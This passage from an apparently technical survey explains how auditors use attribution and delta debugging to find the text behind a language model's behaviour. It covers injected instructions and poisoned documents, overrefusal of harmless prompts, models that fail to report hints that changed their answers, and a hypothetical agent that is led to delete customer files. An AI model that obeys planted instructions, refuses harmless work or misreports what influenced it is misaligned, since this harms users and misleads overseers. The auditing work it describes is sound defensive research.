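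An auditor who runs an open model can also examine its internal computations. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, rank passages by attention weights, the numbers that control how much each word of the input affects each word of the output. Several malicious passages with the same aim split the attention between them, so AttnTrace averages over random subsets of the context, which contain fewer of them. AttnTrace took about ten seconds per answer. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use gradients to estimate all the leave-one-out values together. Their method needs on the order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε evaluations for an error of ε, however long the context is, and they prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better. Their result assumes that the higher-order effects of partly masking the input shrink quickly.

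### TracLLM: halve, score and keep the best

TracLLM, which Wang and colleagues used on the glue answer, scores groups of passages instead of single passages. The auditor chooses K, the number of passages to return.

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group, treating it as one unit.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and delete the rest.
4. If every remaining group is a single passage, stop. Otherwise halve the larger groups and return to step 2.

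With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It keeps five groups, splits each in half, and repeats until it reaches single passages in the sixth round. It scores at most 58 groups in total. If the scores are Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders, that takes up to about 1,160 queries. Scoring all 200 passages individually this way would take 4,000. With n passages and e random orders, the number of queries grows with K · e · log n instead of e · n.

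When a behaviour needs several passages together (an AND), adding one of them has no effect in most orders, because the others aren't all present yet. Wang and colleagues therefore average only the largest 20% of each passage's contributions, which raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90 on one set of poisoned documents. They also run the search with three kinds of score (single-group, leave-one-out and Shapley) and give each passage the highest of the three.

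Suppose the behaviour is a pure AND or a pure OR over a set M, v is a yes-or-no test, the Shapley values are exact, and K is at least the size of M. Then the K passages returned are guaranteed to include every member of M. A group with no member of M never changes the outcome, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with a member has a positive value because it turns a no into a yes when it joins last in an AND or first in an OR. At most K groups contain a member, so all of those groups are kept in each round.

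Estimated values weaken this. If the five members of an AND are in five different groups, each of those groups gets a positive score only if it comes last of the five in at least one order. With 20 orders, there is about a 6% chance in each round that at least one of the five never comes last. That group then scores zero, like the harmless groups, and the search may delete it.

### Why single passages did so well

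To test TracLLM, Wang and colleagues took documents from three datasets, including MuSiQue, whose documents average 11,214 words. They inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places and cut the text into 100-word passages. In a second test, they added five poisoned documents per question to a database and retrieved 50 texts for each question. Each method named five passages, and precision is the share of those that were malicious. The results reported here are for Llama-3.1-8B and, in the second test, the Natural Questions dataset.

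| Method | Injected instructions: precision | Time | Poisoned documents: precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-unit | 0.94 | 4.2 s | 0.87 | 1.8 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 s | 0.24 | 32.5 s |
| Shapley, few orders | 0.68 | 455.9 s | 0.82 | 152.2 s |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 410.7 s | 0.83 | 179.5 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 s | 0.89 | 144.2 s |

Any one of the five injected copies was enough to trigger the behaviour. Leave-one-out scoring failed because four copies remained after each removal, and single-unit scoring succeeded because it tested each copy by itself.

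Single-unit scoring took about a hundredth of TracLLM's time, partly because it makes fewer calls. A document of this length has roughly 112 passages, so single-unit scoring makes about 112 calls, while TracLLM makes up to about a thousand, or nine times as many. The rest of the difference comes from the length of the prompts, which is 100 words for a single passage and often thousands for TracLLM. Comparing single-unit scoring with leave-one-out isolates the effect of length, because leave-one-out makes almost the same number of calls but took 46 times as long.

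Single-unit scoring loses this advantage when the attack has two parts. Wang and colleagues planted one text giving Bob's favourite phrase and another telling the model to answer with that phrase. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, single-unit scoring found 14% of the malicious passages and TracLLM found 95%. With a two-part poisoned document, single-unit scoring found 36% and TracLLM found 91%.

Removing the five passages that TracLLM identified cut the success rate of a three-copy injection on MuSiQue from 0.77 to 0.03. This shows that the five passages form a good removal set, but not that they are a trigger. TracLLM also found the glue joke among 303 Reddit comments when set to return only one comment, with Llama-3.1-8B used in place of Gemini.

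### How pruning can split a pair

Suppose the handbook has two separate pairs. Passage 1 explains "spring cleaning" and passage 8 asks for it, while passage 3 explains "tidying the shelves", also as deleting customer files, and passage 6 asks for that. Then

f(S) = yes exactly when {1, 8} ⊆ S or {3, 6} ⊆ S.

Each trigger has two passages, so K = 2 looks reasonable. TracLLM starts with the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of exactly 1/4, so a tie-break or a little noise decides which two the search keeps. Four of the six choices split both trigger pairs. For example, if the search keeps the first two groups, it has passage 1 without 8 and passage 3 without 6. The remaining passages can't trigger the behaviour, so every later score is zero, but the search still returns two passages.

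The guarantee doesn't apply, because this is an OR of two ANDs. Setting K to 4 would have kept both pairs, but the auditor doesn't know in advance how many passages matter. As a safeguard, the auditor can test the surviving passages together after each round, which adds only six tests for 200 passages and K = 5. If the behaviour has gone, the auditor returns to the previous round and keeps more groups.

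### From a ranking to a trigger

For a closed model, scoring each passage alone with the judge is a sensible start. If one passage produces the behaviour alone and the empty context doesn't, that passage is a minimum trigger, and the auditor only needs to confirm it with fresh queries. If no passage works alone, the auditor needs a ranking that accounts for combinations of passages, from one of the other methods or an open model.

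The safest way to use the ranking is as the order for prefix search:

1. Test the ten highest-ranked passages together, in their original order in the document. If the answer is no, test the top 20, then 40, and so on up to the full context.
2. When a list gives yes, run prefix search on it, taking the passages in ranked order.
3. Try removing each passage from the result, in case the behaviour isn't monotone.

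Suppose the two needed passages rank 3rd and 14th out of 200. The top ten passages don't trigger the behaviour, but the top 20 do. The search then needs at most ten more tests, or 12 in all, compared with up to 24 without a ranking, and almost every query has 20 passages or fewer. A poor ranking adds a few tests, but the search still finds a trigger because the list grows until it works. If the behaviour is monotone, the final trigger is still subset-minimal. With a fixed shortlist, the search can fail because a needed passage left off the list is never added.

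Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use two measures that suit a final check on a shortlist T. They define them for accuracy on a task, but an auditor can use the behaviour's rate r instead:

sufficiency = (r(T) − r(∅)) / (r(U) − r(∅))

removal effect = (r(U) − r(U∖T)) / (r(U) − r(∅))

On Llama 3 8B, TracLLM's top three passages had a sufficiency of 0.75 and a removal effect of 0.38, while ContextCite's had 0.63 and 0.50. So even good methods often omit needed passages or list ones that other passages can replace. Trinh and colleagues also found that rankings changed considerably after they trained a model on some of the context. A passage can score near zero because the model already knows the information in it, which is another reason to measure r(∅).

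If a shortlist has high sufficiency but a low removal effect, another trigger probably lies outside it. Wang and colleagues handle this by deleting the top K passages and running TracLLM again until the output changes. With ten copies of an injected instruction and K = 5, this took 2.11 runs on average and found 80% of the malicious passages. The stopping rule works for an OR, but in an AND with more than K members, deleting any one of them changes the output, so the procedure stops after one run with only part of the trigger. Testing the collected passages alone would show that some are missing.

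## Finding the wording behind refusals and faulty answers

In 2026, several research groups ran delta debugging on language models. The inputs ranged from questions of about eight words to a contract audit with 502 marked paragraphs. The results give some idea of how many queries the search takes in practice and how often changing the text it finds also ends the behaviour.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

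Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones that resemble them, a problem called overrefusal. Zhou and colleagues looked for the wording that triggers these refusals in six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Their prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of requests that sound alarming but are meant to be harmless. Their program, DDOR, uses the version of ddmin that tests only complements. It removes whole sentences first, to keep the shortened prompts readable, and then removes words once a single sentence is left. XSTest prompts average 8 words and OR-Bench prompts 18, so DDOR probably starts by removing words from many of them.

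The model refused the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" If it refuses every fragment that contains "kill", the search takes six queries.

| Query | Fragment sent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | python process running in the background? | Answers |
| 2 | How do I kill a | Refuses |
| 3 | I kill a | Refuses |
| 4 | kill a | Refuses |
| 5 | a | Answers |
| 6 | kill | Refuses |

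Across the six models, the search took 10.6 queries per prompt on XSTest and 17.7 on OR-Bench. Most fragments are shorter than the original prompt, so the queries for each prompt used a total of only about six times as many tokens as the prompt itself on XSTest and nine times as many on OR-Bench. Zhou and colleagues limited the number of queries by running each test once, with the temperature set to zero. GPT-5 accepts only its default temperature of 1, so its results may have varied more than would be expected at zero.

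They also checked their judge, a small safety classifier, against people. Three experts labelled 400 responses from the searches, half of which the classifier had called refusals. The experts disagreed with it on six, all ordinary replies that it had mistaken for refusals. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.97. That is very high, but ddmin can't undo false yeses like these six.

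With GPT-5, the OR-Bench prompts yielded 994 fragments. Some are easy to interpret, such as "counterfeit documents". Others contain an odd leftover word, such as "purposes?" in "loud explosion purposes?" That word may have survived because the question mark is attached to it, and without the mark the input would be a phrase instead of a question. Zhou and colleagues report that all the fragments concern safety topics, and conclude that the search finds what the model's safety training reacts to. This is weak evidence, because the prompts were already full of such topics. A comparison with random fragments of the same length would have been more informative.

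Harmless wording may have this effect because the harmful requests used in safety training also contain harmless phrases. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models learn to associate those phrases with refusal too. In the models' internal representations, harmless requests that they refused were closer to these phrases than harmless requests that they accepted were. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly individual words push a model towards refusing. It also identifies words that make refusal less likely when appended to an unchanged request, so whether a model refuses a fragment can depend on the rest of the prompt.

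### When changing the phrase doesn't end the refusal

After finding a trigger, DDOR uses GPT-4o to replace it with a neutral equivalent, such as "terminate" for "kill", and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Zhou and colleagues compared this with rewriting the whole prompt. The table gives averages over the six models. Similarity is measured between the embeddings of the old and new prompts, with a maximum of 1.

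| Benchmark | Measure | Only the found phrase | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Refusals repaired | 52.0% | 63.9% |
| | Similarity to the original | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| XSTest | Refusals repaired | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| | Similarity to the original | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On OR-Bench, changing only the phrase kept more of the original meaning than rewriting the whole prompt, but its repair rate was 11.9 percentage points lower. Zhou and colleagues explain that rewriting the whole prompt replaces every sensitive term, while DDOR leaves any other triggers in place. This fits the difference between a trigger and a removal set. OR-Bench prompts are about twice as long as those in XSTest, so they have more room for a second phrase that could cause a refusal by itself. The small advantage on XSTest may be noise, since the percentages appear to come from few prompts. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's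 repair rate of 92.31% matches 12 repairs out of 13.

A repair can also fail because the replacement was too close in meaning to the original phrase. The auditor can help separate these cases by deleting the phrase entirely. If the model still refuses, something else in the prompt is enough to cause the refusal, and the auditor can search the remaining text. If the model stops refusing, the phrase mattered and needs a better replacement. Some refusals should remain under any wording. Zhou and colleagues found that some OR-Bench prompts were actually unsafe, which may partly explain why even full rewriting failed on more than a third of the prompts.

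A prompt can contain several 1-minimal triggers, but DDOR returns only one of them. The DDOR paper says that finding them all would take too many queries and that one is enough for testing and repair. On OR-Bench, one was enough for repair only about half the time. The paper also says that refusals may not be monotone, so a fragment may cause a refusal for a different reason from the full prompt.

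Another of their experiments suggests that non-monotone behaviour is common. They had a model write new, harmless prompts around the fragments they had found. Qwen3-30B had refused the fragments on their own, but it refused only 29.6% of the 352 prompts that contained one fragment. It refused 37.9% of prompts with two fragments and 31.1% of those with three. The new prompts could use a fragment's words in any order, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the surrounding text seems to have prevented a refusal in most cases. A model that refuses "kill" on its own therefore won't necessarily refuse every sentence containing it.

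DDOR also worked on Aider, a coding assistant, running GPT-5 mini. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests built from the fragments, and changing the phrases identified by DDOR repaired 121 of these refusals.

### Searching only the passages the model cites

A few dozen queries are affordable for a short question, but each query costs more when the input is long. Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, reduced the number of units by asking the model which ones it had used. They worked at Amazon Web Services, on software that sends long documents to a model. The method has four steps:

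1. Put a unique tag around each sentence or paragraph. The program computes the tag from the text inside it, so it can check later whether the model has quoted that text exactly.
2. Tell the model to cite the tags of the passages it uses in its reasoning.
3. Collect the cited passages from a run that gave a wrong answer.
4. Run delta debugging on those passages only, repeating each test and requiring a minimum number of wrong answers.

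The main case was a service that checks whether an analyst has entered a contract's terms correctly in a database. It kept reporting that two account numbers differed when they were the same. The input had 502 marked paragraphs of instructions, contract text and data. The model cited 21 of them, and the search reduced these to three in 28 runs, one each from the instructions, the contract and the data.

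The instruction required 12-digit account numbers to match strictly and didn't mention hyphens, so the model treated "1111-2222-3333" and "111122223333" as different. The developers corrected the instruction and the error disappeared. All three paragraphs were necessary for the error, so you couldn't tell from the search result which one was at fault, and someone still had to read them to find the bad rule. Amazon's coding assistant also found it when given the full input, the three paragraphs and the wrong output, and changed two lines of the instructions.

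In a controlled test, Zhu and colleagues planted false statements in a description of a family tree. The model cited 13 passages for its wrong answer, and the search reduced them to seven, including the planted errors. The wrong answer also depended on the other passages in the seven, so a minimal trigger for a false conclusion can consist mostly of true statements.

The method tests a subset of citations by leaving the whole document in the input and writing the start of the model's reply, which lists only those citations. The model then completes the reply. In the audit case, three paragraphs were enough to steer the model to the wrong answer while the other 499 were still available to it, but those three may not produce the error on their own. The method also needs an API that lets the caller write the start of the reply.

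Narrowing the search from 502 paragraphs to 21 may save fewer queries than those numbers suggest. For a monotone behaviour, prefix search needs at most 36 tests to find three needed paragraphs among 502, and at most 20 to find them among 21, so the saving is at most 16 tests. It would be larger with ddmin, or if the trigger consisted of many paragraphs.

### Do the citations include the cause?

The shortcut works only if the model cites what influenced it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on eleven models with questions about the family tree. Every model answered every question correctly when the input contained only the cited passages. When those passages were removed, ten models answered at most 5% of the questions correctly. Llama 4 Maverick still answered 23.3% correctly because it found a longer route through the family tree. Because the researchers deleted text in this test, the results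 are good evidence that the cited passages were enough and usually necessary.

But these questions are a favourable case, because the model can't answer them without the facts in the context and nothing discourages it from citing those facts in its explanation. An auditor is often looking for an influence the model may be less likely to mention, such as a hint or an injected instruction.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, studied one such influence, an answer suggested by the user. They asked eleven frontier models factual questions with and without the suggestion. They counted it as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in four attempts without it. Each model also had to name the information it had relied on. When the suggestion was influential, nine of the models named it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5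 mini named it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

When a user's suggestion causes the answer, then, a search limited to what most of these models cite would usually miss it. Models may acknowledge the influence of documents more often. When Zhou, Sang and colleagues gave a small open model passages arguing for a wrong answer, it tended to make the opposite mistake, crediting passages that hadn't affected its answer. They trained several small models to report influences more accurately, but an outside auditor can't retrain the model under investigation.

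If the API returns the model's reasoning, the auditor should collect citations from it too. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave hints to twelve open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A simpler keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

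Evidence about ordinary retrieved documents is more mixed. In a worked example in *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the output noticeably, while removing one of the cited documents had little effect. The example used a single question and a model with three billion parameters, and the threshold for "influential" was set so that about half the documents would pass. *OmniTrace* (2026) compared the passages a model cited with an equal number that a tracing method picked out as the model wrote. Hiding the traced passages had 1.7 times as much effect as hiding the cited ones. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on videos, so an auditor who adds tags should check that the original behaviour still occurs.

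Citing a passage that had no influence is an easier mistake to correct, because the search only has to remove the passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one in seven citations has this problem on questions based on Wikipedia. *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that such estimates are hard to make when sources overlap, because removing a passage the model used may then change little.

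An auditor can check citations with the same two tests used for a detector's findings, first keeping only the cited text and then removing only that text. If the cited passages alone don't produce the behaviour, the auditor should search the full context.

### A score for errors that come and go

Zhu and colleagues used a different method when the same input gave different answers from run to run. They run the input at least ten times, treat the most common answer as correct and the others as failures, and calculate a suspiciousness score for each passage s:

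score(s) = (share of failing runs that cite s) − (share of passing runs that cite s)

A passage that the model cites in every failing run and no passing run scores 1. A strongly negative score suggests that the model fails when it overlooks the passage. With three failing and seven passing runs, a passage cited in two of the failures and one of the passes scores 2/3 − 1/7 ≈ 0.52.

They applied this to the contract service when it became inconsistent about spending commitments, giving three different answers in ten runs. The two passages with high scores were part of the main contract and an instruction to look for commitments in the main contract or its amendments. The instruction had no rule for which should take priority when they disagreed. The developers added one, and the service then read commitments consistently. Amazon's coding assistant proposed a similar rule when given the input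 and the five highest-scoring passages, and all ten runs with its version gave the correct answer.

With only ten runs, a passage can score high by chance. If the model cites each of 20 passages at random in half of its runs, and three of the ten runs fail, the chance that at least one passage scores 0.7 or more is about 44%. The highest score in the contract case was 0.70. A high score is a reason to edit the passage and run the input again, as Zhu and colleagues did with the assistant's rule.

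Treating the most common answer as correct is also risky. One example question is whether a program on Amazon's cloud has to belong to the same account as the files it is built from. Zhu and colleagues first present "yes" as the wrong answer, caused by an outdated sentence in the documentation. When they later use the question to illustrate the score, seven of the ten runs answer "yes", and the method labels the three "no" answers as failures. If the correct answer is still "no", the method is using the score to find what led the model to answer correctly.

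The score comes from methods for locating faults in ordinary programs. Kapugama (2026), in *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, calculates such scores for lines of code, using the passing and failing inputs that ddmin has produced. An auditor could similarly reuse saved tests to score the units of a context without new queries. These scores could be misleading, though, because ddmin doesn't choose its subsets at random.

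### What six models needed from one example

Delta debugging can also find which parts of a prompt keep a model working correctly. Alfageeh and colleagues used it to shorten a 1,749-character worked example on logical formulas. They ran the search separately for six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two temperatures. The search removed 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

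The example contained labelled requests, short statements of what each one required, formulas combining those statements, and notes on how one request related to the next.

| Part of the example | Characters removed, average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Notes relating one request to the next | 72.6% | 26.3 |
| Labels of the requirements | 53.6% | 16.7 |
| Logical formulas | 50.6% | 22.9 |
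| Statements of the requirements | 45.5% | 22.7 |
| Labels of the requests | 42.6% | 17.1 |

Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that the models need the example's logical skeleton but not most of the explanation. The averages support this, but the search still removed around half of the skeleton, and the results varied widely, even for a single model. Changing only the temperature for Qwen-2.5-32b moved the share removed from 70.4% to 55.7%. Since ddmin returns one of possibly many 1-minimal results, a single different test result early in the search can change which text remains.

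They also tried each shortened example on the other five models, which gives 30 pairings. At temperature zero, 22 pairings produced usable formulas, but only eight reproduced the original formulas every time. The average accuracy of the 22 was 78.1%. If the eight pairings without usable formulas count as zero, the average for all 30 is about 57%. At temperature 0.5, 28 pairings produced usable formulas and seven were perfect.

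The shortest examples tended to transfer badly to other models. Llama-3.3-70B's example had about 29 tokens and an average accuracy below 50% on other models at temperature zero, while Gemma-2-9b's had about 90 tokens and averaged 96.7%. Length didn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen-2.5-32b's example had about 63 tokens and worked on none of the others. Auditors who search on an inexpensive model should therefore expect to repeat at least the final tests on the model they are auditing.

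The study covers a single prompt with two test inputs, so it provides little evidence about what prompts need to contain in general. Alfageeh and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to other subjects or to commercial frontier models.

### Instructions for agents

In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) used ddmin on the instructions that coding agents load for particular jobs. Each set of instructions, called a skill, has a short description that the agent reads to decide whether to load the rest. They split each description into clauses and searched for the fewest that would still lead a model to choose the right skill. In each test, the model chose among the real skill, four similar ones and a decoy written by another model.

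This simulated test took about two seconds, but its results often failed in practice. Gao and colleagues tried 600 shortened descriptions in Claude Code, a real coding agent. Of these, 252 worked immediately and 245 worked after the program restored some deleted text. Another 39 needed their original descriptions, and the remaining 64 skills didn't load even with the originals. The shortened description therefore failed for 53% of the 536 skills that could load at all. ddmin may not have caused every failure, because a model also paraphrased and polished the text after the search. But the simulated choice was clearly easier than the real one, so a trigger found with a substitute needs to be tested on the real system.

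### Reports, duplicates and regression tests

Red teams, which look for ways to make a model misbehave, often produce long conversations in which only part of the text is needed to cause the misbehaviour. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends sorting successful attacks by importance, turning some of them into reproducible test cases, and rerunning those tests whenever the system changes. Reduction would fit between sorting the attacks and writing the tests.

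A developer who receives a report with the shortened input doesn't have to read the whole conversation. The report should also include the parts that stayed fixed during the search, the model version and settings, and how often the behaviour occurs. The team should keep the original conversation in case the short version triggers the behaviour for a different reason. A short trigger for harmful behaviour may be easier to reuse than the full conversation, so the team should limit who can see it.

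Reduction can also reveal duplicates. If two long conversations shrink to nearly the same trigger, they are probably one finding. Software testers face a similar problem with crashes, and *GPTrace* (2025) addresses it by turning crash reports into embeddings and grouping those that are close together. Zhou and colleagues used a similar method to sort their 994 refusal fragments into 15 groups. Kumbhakern and Gopinath note that automated testing can produce thousands of failing inputs. They suggest shortening these with a reducer that needs little compute and reserving the language model for choosing which failures to investigate.

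Different triggers can come from the same fault, because one conversation can contain several triggers and the search returns only one. A more direct check is to fix one finding and rerun the others. Those that stop working may share its cause, although a broad fix can also block unrelated attacks.

A shortened input used as a regression test takes fewer tokens per run but covers fewer wordings. A developer could make the test pass by blocking one phrase, and the same request in other words would still succeed. The new model may also show the behaviour on the original but not on the short version, much as some shortened examples failed to transfer between models. The team should therefore keep the original and a few paraphrases alongside the short version. They should also run each input several times. If a behaviour occurs on 30% of calls, it takes nine runs to bring the chance of missing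 it below 5%.

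## Finding what drives an agent's conduct in a long run

An AI agent produces part of its own input, because its reasoning, its tool calls and their results become context for its later steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this record a trajectory. Trajectories often run past 40 steps when an agent resolves a software issue, and on long tasks they can exceed 100,000 tokens. An early mistake can spread through the later steps, so a failure may appear far from its cause.

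Suppose the assistant with the eight-passage handbook works for 12 steps. At step 3 it reads the handbook, where passage 1 explains "spring cleaning" and passage 8 contains the request to do it. At step 4 it writes, "First I'll delete the old customer files." It looks up the files over the next few steps and deletes them at step 12. An auditor can ask which text in the record makes the model delete the files at step 12, or which earlier step changed how the run ended. These questions need different tests and can have different answers.

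### The next action and the final outcome

The question about the next action is easier to answer. The auditor takes the record as it stood before step 12, removes some units, sends the rest to the model and checks whether its next action is still to delete the files. Nobody has to carry out the deletion, so the test needs no environment, and all the search methods for ordinary contexts apply.

But the units depend on each other more than passages do. A tool result makes no sense without the call that produced it, so the two should form one unit. If the auditor removes the step that listed the files, later messages mention file names that were never introduced, and the model may stop to ask about them, which leaves the test unresolved.

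The model's own messages can also trigger its later behaviour. The sentence from step 4 is probably enough by itself to make the model delete the files. A search can correctly return it as a 1-minimal trigger, but the auditor still won't know where the plan came from. To find out, the auditor can treat the message at step 4 as a new behaviour and search the record before it, which leads back to passages 1 and 8.

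An auditor can't answer the question about the outcome by editing the record at step 12. If the auditor deletes the handbook from that record, the plan from step 4 is still there and the agent still deletes the files. If the auditor instead goes back to step 3, removes passage 8 and lets the agent continue, the plan never appears. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) calls the first result a direct effect of what the agent sees and the second a total effect. It also warns that an edited record may no longer match the world. If the agent has already deleted half the files, a record without those deletions wrongly implies that the files are still there.

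They sort edits to an agent's history into four kinds:

| Edit | Example in the handbook run |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Replace the plan at step 4 with "I'll answer the question first" |
| Change the source | Present the same plan as a message from the user |
| Substitute neutral history of the same length | Replace the handbook with eight harmless passages |
| Insert an error | Add a false tool result to a run that went well |

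Changing the source of a passage can greatly change how a model responds to it. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought. An auditor should therefore keep each unit in its original role when shortening a record.

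Published work on what drives an agent's next action mostly ranks the earlier parts of the run. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores those parts and then the sentences inside them, using eight trajectories built for the purpose. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) turns the same ranking task into a benchmark. A further test is needed to show that the top-ranked parts are together enough to produce the action.

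### Replay with a placebo

To find out which step changed the outcome, the auditor replays the run:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's context to the point just before the chosen step.
2. Change one thing, such as the action or a tool result.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, several times.
4. Restore the same point again and let the agent continue without the change, the same number of times.
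5. Compare how often the two sets of runs fail.

The unchanged runs in step 4 are a control. Without them, a successful rerun is weak evidence that the auditor found the cause, because the agent may have succeeded by chance. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) compared ways of fixing failed web tasks by teams of agents. Starting again with no guidance worked best for every team, ahead of reruns guided by the agent's own reflection or by a critic. Reruns also turned some successes into failures.

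Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built the placebo into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The diagnosing model read a complete failed run and named one step and one replacement action. The program restored the state by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matched the recording exactly. It then executed the replacement and let the agent finish alone. The score, called causal repair, is

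(success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the original action)

with five continuations for each rate. The diagnosing model could not slip advice to the agent, because the program discarded or shortened any free text in the replacement action.

The test used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, since a run that often succeeds on a second try is a poor test of a diagnosis. Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at 32.3. The order means little, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. There were five failures that no model repaired.

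The placebo, which restarted the run at a random step with the original action, led to success 27.7% of the time. The agent succeeded 48.7% of the time after GPT-6 Luna's replacements and 45.5% after Claude Opus 5.5's. Subtracting the placebo puts Opus ahead, with 42.9 points to Luna's 37.1.

In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. For seven of them, all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email. Two others went back to step 34 and made the agent look up a particular order, which raised successes from none in five to three in five. Another changed a refund at step 42 and had no successes, compared with three for the placebo. With only five runs on each side, a difference of three successes to none is weak evidence. If neither action were better and three of the ten runs succeeded,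 all three successes would come from runs with the replacement about 8% of the time.

Both the email and the order lookup count as good repairs. Canale and Soulis state that a repair can work without changing the root cause. If an agent skips the policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, changing either step can make the run succeed. A successful repair is therefore closer to a removal set than to a trigger.

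The diagnoses also varied. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna a second time, it chose the same step for only 74% of the failures. A good diagnosis after the fact also doesn't imply good supervision. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it was given the whole failed run, but 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run without knowing how it would end.

### The cost of replaying every step

Testing all 66 steps of an average run, with five changed and five unchanged continuations per step, takes 660 continuations. If each continuation lasts 33 steps on average, that is about 22,000 model calls, whereas finding a trigger for a single action might take a hundred.

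In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a small predictor of which events are worth replaying. It uses 13 features of each event, such as how central it is to the flow of messages and how uncertain the model seemed. On kinds of run not included in its training, the predictor found 93% of the five most influential events, compared with 73% for a simpler linear score. But it was trained on leave-one-out replays, so it will probably rank an event low if another could have had the same effect.

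Binary search is another way to save calls. The auditor restarts the agent from the middle of the run without changing anything. If the agent often succeeds, the decisive step probably comes after the restart point, and if it nearly always fails, the step probably comes before it. Seven restart points are enough for a run of 66 steps, which means 70 continuations at ten per point. This assumes that recovery never gets easier as the run goes on, which may be false. In the email example, unchanged restarts succeeded in none of five runs from step 34 but in three of five from step 42, though this too could be chance.

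These searches look for one influential step. The closest analogue to searching a run for a minimal set of steps comes from Valle and colleagues, who applied delta debugging to long sequences of events in cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software). The tester controls that input sequence, but an agent chooses its own next step, so deleting one step may mean that later ones don't happen.

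### How faithful a replay is

Replay assumes that the restored state matches the original, and this assumption can be wrong without any visible sign. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so different calls failed after the restart. When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

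Checking restored copies against each other is therefore not enough, and the auditor should also compare an unedited copy with the original run. The final result of the task never changed in this experiment, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the difference. If a trigger is defined by a rate, it may not matter which tool calls fail, as long as they fail equally often in both sets of runs. Rates are often all an auditor can use anyway. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of the four replies they could compare matched the original.

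In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested replay on 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone, email and payment apps. They reran the recorded code without calling a model. A replay counted as faithful if the printed outputs, the database changes and the benchmark's verdict all matched twice.

| What had to match | Recorded settings | Random numbers reset before each step |
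|---|---|---|
| Outputs, database and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the rejected replays differed only in printed text, such as a login's expiry time. But in four cases, the outputs and verdict matched while the phone app's database contained different data.

A replay that passes every check can still behave differently later. In one case, Liu and Lu took two accepted reconstructions of the same run, logged out of an account in each, and then tried to use an earlier login. The first reconstruction accepted it and added a playlist, but the second refused. Repeated logins had produced different credentials in the first reconstruction and identical ones in the second, so logging out cancelled the earlier login only in the second.

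A minimal trigger found by replay therefore holds for the reconstructed environment, which may differ from the original. An auditor could conclude that a step was necessary when removing it only shifted the random numbers and made a later tool call fail. Starting the changed and unchanged runs from the same restored copy makes the comparison fair, but if the copy is wrong, both sets of runs share the error and the result may not explain the original run. Repeating the final tests with several random seeds would help identify steps that matter only by chance.

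Dropping every run that doesn't replay would bias an audit towards simple cases. With the recorded settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed the strict check, and none of the 20 runs that used several apps did. After Liu and Lu reset the random numbers, 21 of the 24 longer runs passed.

### Removing details from misconduct scenarios

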